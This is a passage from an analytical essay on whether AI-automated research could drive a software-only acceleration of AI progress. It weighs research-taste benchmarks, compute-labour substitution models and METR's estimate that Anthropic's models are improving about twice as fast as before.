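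The human results are also very different. Jaffe and Sherburn gave experts a problem and 40 hours of compute, and none of them invented anything. Owen and Bye chose a published success for comparison, which leaves out the teams that tried to improve post-training and found nothing worth publishing. Most of the experts in *TasteVal* would probably have failed InnovationEval too. InnovationEval has tested only one discovery so far. Sol was already behind the experts in *TasteVal*, with a multiplier of 0.59.

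Other tests with open-ended problems have had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of compute on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The agents misjudged what would make the research publishable, and they were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working.

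*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results for 45 research tasks with up to 12 H100-hours each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and a theoretically perfect score. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. These numbers look low partly because a perfect score may be impossible. For example, if a task counts zero loss as perfect but the lowest achievable loss is 1.9, a researcher starting from a baseline loss of 3.0 could close at most 37% of the gap.

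Yi and Gosai's observations of the agents' behaviour are more informative. The agents often stopped early or tested the wrong ideas. *TasteVal* doesn't penalise stopping early, because its Researchers have to continue until they run out of compute or time.

### How much better are the best researchers?

Until recently, forecasters had to rely on people's guesses about how much researchers' skill affects AI progress. In its note on compute bottlenecks, Forethought cites a survey in which Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers to compare a company where every researcher is as good as its median employee with one where every researcher is as good as its top employee. The median answer was that AI progress would be six times as fast at the second company.

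Lifland and Kokotajlo also worked on AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that treats coding and taste separately. Its *Takeoff Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" by how well it implements experiments, regardless of how well it chooses them. The scenario estimates that a company's median and best researchers differ by about a factor of three in taste alone.

A survey of eight people is weak evidence, and the sixfold estimate compares two hypothetical companies. A real company already has some excellent researchers and presumably lets them make many of the important choices. The corresponding estimate for replacing a real company's researchers with people as good as its best one is only about 2.5-fold.

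These speed-ups also shouldn't be read as compute multipliers. If doubling the number of experiments makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, a sixfold speed-up is equivalent to running 36 times as many experiments. On that assumption, the survey responses imply a far larger compute multiplier for the best researchers than the 2.3 measured for Opus 5.5. But respondents were judging everything that makes a researcher good, including the choice of problems, whereas *TasteVal* assigns the problems and compares models with the best expert on each one.

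*TasteVal* could help replace these guesses, because Jaffe and Sherburn found large differences between their experts. Comparing how much compute each expert needed to reach the same score would directly estimate the gap in taste, at least on small problems. The estimate would be rough, with only about three experts per task, but still better than asking people to imagine the gap.

### From one chip to frontier research

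The experiments in one *TasteVal* attempt use at most about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP in total, about 1/70,000 of a 10^25 FLOP run. Opus 5.5 divided this compute among about 24 experiments, which took less than two hours each on average, so it could change its plans more than 20 times. A laboratory whose large experiments take weeks may get only three or four rounds of experiments before it has to commit to a recipe.

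Choosing each experiment well helps less when there are fewer rounds. In the learning-rate example, eight runs in sequence do as well as nearly 60 evenly spaced ones, but three runs in sequence narrow the best value to 38% of the range, about as well as four or five evenly spaced ones. Laboratories can run many experiments in parallel, but that doesn't give them more rounds. For the same reason, a multiplier of 2 in *TasteVal* means half the time on the same chip, but it might not let a laboratory finish in the same time with half the chips.

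Earlier agents had trouble with long projects. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, compared o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 61 experts on seven research tasks. The agents beat the experts when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time. *TasteVal* shows no sign of experts catching up in this way, as Opus 5.5's multiplier stays between 2.0 and 2.4 for every budget from 10 to 40 hours of compute. Forty hours is still short compared with a frontier project.

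The clean scores are a bigger concern. Frontier researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress, and it may be misleading. Jaffe and Sherburn simulated this on four tasks by withholding the validation data and the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had the scores and would probably have done worse without them too.

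Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5 both built their own test sets in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing what to measure is part of research taste, but the Researcher doesn't have to make that choice in the standard version of *TasteVal*.

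Some features of *TasteVal* may instead make the models look worse than they are. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, about 32 times as much as an attempt by Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn also did little to get the best performance out of the models, and AI companies may not yet have trained their models specifically for taste. So the multiplier for small, clearly scored experiments could soon be well above 2.3.

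Even a high multiplier of this kind wouldn't show that taste can replace validation runs. In *TasteVal*, the Researcher submits something it has already tested at full size, so it never has to judge whether a recipe will still work in a model 1,000 times larger. A laboratory can count on the multiplier only for its small runs, which may use less than half of its compute. In *LinMix*, models with at least a billion parameters used about three quarters of the total. If a laboratory with the same split had a multiplier of 2.3 for its smaller runs only, it would save 14% of its compute, for an overall multiplier of about 1.16. If good judgment also let it skip half of the large runs, the overall multiplier would be about 2.1.

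## What follows for software-only acceleration

If better judgment lets a laboratory learn as much from half the compute, its research speeds up once. A software-only acceleration also requires each improvement in AI to make the next one arrive sooner, even though good ideas get harder to find. Whether this can happen depends on how far a growing supply of research labour can make up for a fixed supply of experiments.

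### How labour and compute combine

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if the shortage limits output anyway. In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson uses a standard formula that covers both cases:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, all equal to 1 today. α is the weight on compute, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), that ceiling is 32 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2 and about 6 times at ρ = −0.4. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling.

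| Research labour, relative to today | Pace at ρ = 0 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI took a ρ near −0.4 from an estimate for American manufacturing and argued that complementarity this strong would make a software-only acceleration fizzle out early. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that differences within this range matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the difference is already threefold at 1,000 times today's labour, which seems large enough to matter.

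The ceiling also depends heavily on α, which gets much less attention. If a laboratory spends its research budget efficiently, α is the share that goes to compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest were all experimental compute, α would be 2/3 and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would fall from 32 to 7.6.

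### Reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust values of ρ from other industries. Those estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas an AI laboratory's research labour could grow by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but not the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster.

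Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks. The economist Chad Jones suggests this is because firms eventually reorganise production to suit the inputs they have. A factory might take decades to do that, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They might, but they would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

Davidson's other main reason is that the ceilings look too low. He finds it implausible that unlimited, maximally capable researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, since they could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the code. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, which is a good reason to distrust estimates from manufacturing. But his argument is weaker evidence for a high ceiling, because it assumes that small experiments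 and careful design can replace most large experiments.

There is also some evidence that extra thinking eventually adds little. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on people diminished much more slowly. More capable agents might level off later, so the test doesn't establish a permanent limit.

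Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship in AI research itself. In their model, algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

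dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ

where F combines compute and labour in the same way as Davidson's formula and θ is a constant. The parameter λ, at most 1, allows for people getting in each other's way when many work at once. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. Once AI can do the research, the amount of labour grows in proportion to A, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers.

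Whitfill and Wu measure substitutability by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If labour and compute are substitutes, F eventually grows in proportion to A, and progress becomes explosive when φ + λ > 1. If they are complements, fixed compute limits F, and progress becomes explosive only when φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 fairly implausible because a constant team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

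Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the mix of compute and staff changed as their relative price changed. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

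When compute was measured in near-frontier experiments instead, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was −0.10. Frontier runs had grown so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation got cheaper. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

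The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu took OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute, 1:3, from a single report and applied it to every company in every year. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies a ratio of about 9:1.

A wrong but constant ratio would only shift the intercept of the regression and leave the estimated elasticity unchanged, though a ratio that changed over time could change the estimate a lot. The problem is worse when Whitfill and Wu count experiments, because a constant ratio means the number of near-frontier experiments never varies in the data. That makes it hard to learn how companies respond to changes in that number, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

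The other estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity for raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but in their model a value below 1 changes the condition for an explosion from φ + λ > 1 to φ > 1. They also co-authored the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

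### An extrapolation factor that grows

The number of near-frontier experiments in Whitfill and Wu's model is

E = x · K_res/K_train

where K_res is research compute, K_train is the compute of a frontier run and x is the extrapolation factor.

A constant x, however large, does not affect their condition for an explosion. Suppose a new theory raises x from 100 to 10,000. If experiments and labour are complements, the ceiling on F rises a hundredfold, and with λ = 0.5 the ceiling on the pace of progress rises tenfold. But once labour is abundant, dA/dt is again proportional to A^φ, so with φ below 1 the growth rate starts much higher and then falls as A rises.

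The result changes if x keeps growing as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu do not work out this case, so what follows is an extension of their model. Let x be proportional to A^χ, where χ measures how quickly extrapolation improves with algorithmic efficiency. With fixed chips, E then grows as A^χ while labour grows as A. The slower-growing of two complementary inputs determines how fast F grows, so F eventually grows as A^min(χ,1). Progress is explosive if

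φ + min(χ, 1) · λ > 1

At χ = 0 this is the original condition for complements. At χ = 1 or above it is the same as the condition for substitutes, because experiments then keep up with labour. For φ below 1, it can also be written as

min(χ, 1) · λ/(1 − φ) > 1

The return to research is λ/(1 − φ). Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With a return of exactly 1, even χ = 1 gives only exponential growth. With a return of 2, χ would have to be above 0.5 for growth to be faster than exponential.

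Much of the dispute about near-frontier experiments is about the value of χ. If an experiment has to use a fixed fraction of frontier compute, x is constant and χ is 0. If it only has to reach a fixed level of capability, doubling algorithmic efficiency halves the compute it needs, and χ is 1. Davidson's argument that better algorithms allow more experiments assumes that χ is close to 1.

Barnett's catalogue allows a historical estimate of χ, since the compute of notable models grew about 1.6-fold a year relative to the compute behind a typical published idea. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, χ was about 0.45, and an explosion would require a return to research above 2.2. This estimate is very rough because researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to find the smallest experiment that would work, whereas AI researchers with a fixed supply would have much more.

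The value of x can't exceed K_train/K_min, where K_min is the compute of the smallest run that still gives researchers the information they need. With a frontier run of 10^25 FLOP and a smallest informative run of 10^19 FLOP, the limit is a million, so a laboratory that starts at x = 1,000 can improve it only another thousandfold. At χ = 1, the laboratory would reach the limit after a thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, well short of the 100,000-fold increase in Davidson's definition. The condition would then go back to φ > 1, unless better algorithms also kept reducing K_min.

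### Discovering a gain and using it

Forecasting how an idea will perform at some scale takes much less compute than training at that scale. Suppose researchers correctly predict from small runs that an idea has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 at 10^25 FLOP and 18 at 10^27. If their laboratory has only 10^25 FLOP for a training run, it gets a gain of 3. In general, if f(C) is the idea's gain at training compute C, a laboratory with compute C₀ gets a gain of f(C₀), however well it can predict the gain at other scales.

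Forecasts that simply extrapolate from past algorithmic progress usually assume that capability depends on A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, so that better algorithms can replace compute without limit. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative, in which capability is min(A, T) × T. If T is 100 and A rises from 20 to 100, capability rises fivefold. After that, better algorithms, including any invented by an AI system, add nothing until the laboratory gets more compute.

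The truth is probably between these two cases, because even the Transformer gave a sizable gain in tiny models. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the historical pattern may partly result from growing compute. Companies that expected bigger runs every year had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that make better use of the runs those chips allow, as academic groups already do. Economists call this directed technical change. It is a plausible prediction of what researchers would try, but nobody has measured how much progress they would make.

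Training compute can also grow somewhat on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose the final training run takes 10% of a laboratory's research and development compute and experiments take the other 90%. If better judgment halves the compute needed for experiments, the final run can grow 5.5-fold. A gain that rises with training compute C as C^0.39, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, would nearly double. The laboratory can't repeat this for long, and the larger final run makes each near-frontier experiment require more compute.

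Other algorithmic gains can sometimes take the place of the missing compute. Suppose a new design overtakes the current one only at 10 × C₀, and a separate improvement gives both designs a scale-invariant gain of 10. Both then perform at C₀ as they used to at 10 × C₀, so the new design overtakes the current one at C₀. The same probably applies to reasoning training, which needs a model that sometimes solves the problems, because better pretraining can produce such a model without more compute.

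Software improvements cannot substitute for physical scale when a gain depends on the actual size of the model or the amount of text. For example, multi-query attention saves memory, which would be less valuable if a software improvement let developers use a small model in place of a large one. A laboratory therefore has to know why each gain grows with scale, as well as how fast, to tell which scale-dependent ideas it can use with its present chips.

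### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each gain in AI capability must increase research effort to keep progress from slowing, an approach that doesn't require choosing a production function. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Doubling effective training compute adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, research effort has to double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles to keep progress at a constant rate. Each 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, an increase of at least 0.154 per point on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 15%.

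Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 0.09. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive when models had gained about 16 points since the first coding agents. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives 0.087. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, less than the required 100%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Staff productivity is also only one part of research effort, since experiments need compute too. But each extra point has probably had a larger effect recently than the average over all 16, so the present value could be closer to the threshold than 0.09 is.

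The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve when compute stays fixed. The return of 1 assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an estimate from a period when compute was growing rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining progress is 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Using 2.5 raises the threshold to about 0.18, and 1.5 raises it to 0.42. The right figure for a laboratory with fixed frontier compute is unknown, but ignoring the dependence on scale makes the loop look stronger than it is.

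Research taste could add to the feedback by making each experiment more productive. On *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points of ECI since December 2025, equivalent to 0.151 per point. Jaffe and Sherburn added this to the model for a fully automated laboratory. Let S_E be the share of research spending that goes to experiments and S_K the share that goes to running AI researchers, with S_E + S_K = 1. Progress then sustains itself if

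γS_K + 0.151S_E > 0.154

where γ measures how much a more capable AI researcher is worth compared with simply running more copies. For almost any split of spending, this holds when γ is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of the range qualifies. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, only the upper half does, and none of it does once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

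The calculation assumes that taste saves as much compute on frontier research as on tasks that fit on one chip. Suppose instead that three quarters of experimental compute goes to large runs, as in *LinMix*, and that taste makes only the small runs more productive. Taste's contribution then starts at 0.038 per point instead of 0.151. With spending split equally between experiments and AI researchers, γ would have to be about 0.27, near the top of the range.

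Further improvements in taste also contribute less and less, because large runs take up a growing share of the remaining compute. Even if researchers needed no small runs, they would save only a quarter of their compute, which is equivalent to having a third more. Taste can sustain an acceleration only if it also reduces the compute used for large validation runs.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind AI 2027, to estimate the probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Under Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, taste doubles about every 8 points of ECI, and 51% of simulations produce such a singularity. Using 4.6 points instead raises the share to 88% and moves the median date for artificial superintelligence from mid-2030 to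 late 2028.

*TasteVal* assumes here that the recent trend continues, that it applies to frontier research, and that skills it doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. It calls the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The 95% interval for the doubling is 3.1 to 8.8 points, so the data are compatible with no change from Kokotajlo's assumption. The result is most useful for showing how strongly the forecast depends on this one number.

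### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on AI speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

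The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

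A doubling in overall pace implies a larger speed-up in research labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that training compute also contributes to capability, so software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and ρ is 0, that takes roughly the square of the software speed-up, or 6 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra guesses about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

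These figures can't show whether software progress will reach a ceiling. In Davidson's formula with equal weights, making software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast takes 8 to 12 times as much labour at ρ = −0.2 and 11 to 22 times as much at ρ = −0.4. A self-reported speed-up of 12 fits either value about equally well, but software progress can become at most 32 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and about 6 times as fast at ρ = −0.4. The two values give clearly different predictions only at speed-ups well beyond those METR observed.

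Compute was also growing. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But a company can also give its researchers more compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic would want to do this because faster researchers have more ideas to test.

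Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes labour 2.5 times as productive and the company also gives its researchers 2.5 times as much compute, progress becomes 2.5 times as fast, and AI directly contributes 55% of the increase on a log scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI itself. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of what Anthropic did. It also assumes that the company could keep adding research compute at about the same cost, which is doubtful when chips are scarce.

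Even so, the model suggests that if experimental compute stayed constant, the same 2.5-fold increase in labour productivity would make software progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

If the number of chips were fixed, training compute would also stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so compute supplied nearly three fifths of the growth in effective compute. Without growth in training compute, software would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to keep capability rising at the old rate. A 1.7-fold speed-up would leave overall progress about 30% slower than before AI began to help. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as a more recent estimate suggests, the same speed-up would keep progress at about its old pace.

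According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. That forecast is for a company that can keep adding compute, so it doesn't apply to one with a fixed stock of chips.

Better data could separate the two causes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things the company wants to make public. A record of experimental compute over time would show whether it grew as research sped up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying research teams' labour and compute, with AI agents supplying the labour to save money. If extra agents kept speeding up teams whose compute stayed fixed, that would be much better evidence for software-only acceleration than a doubled pace at a growing company.
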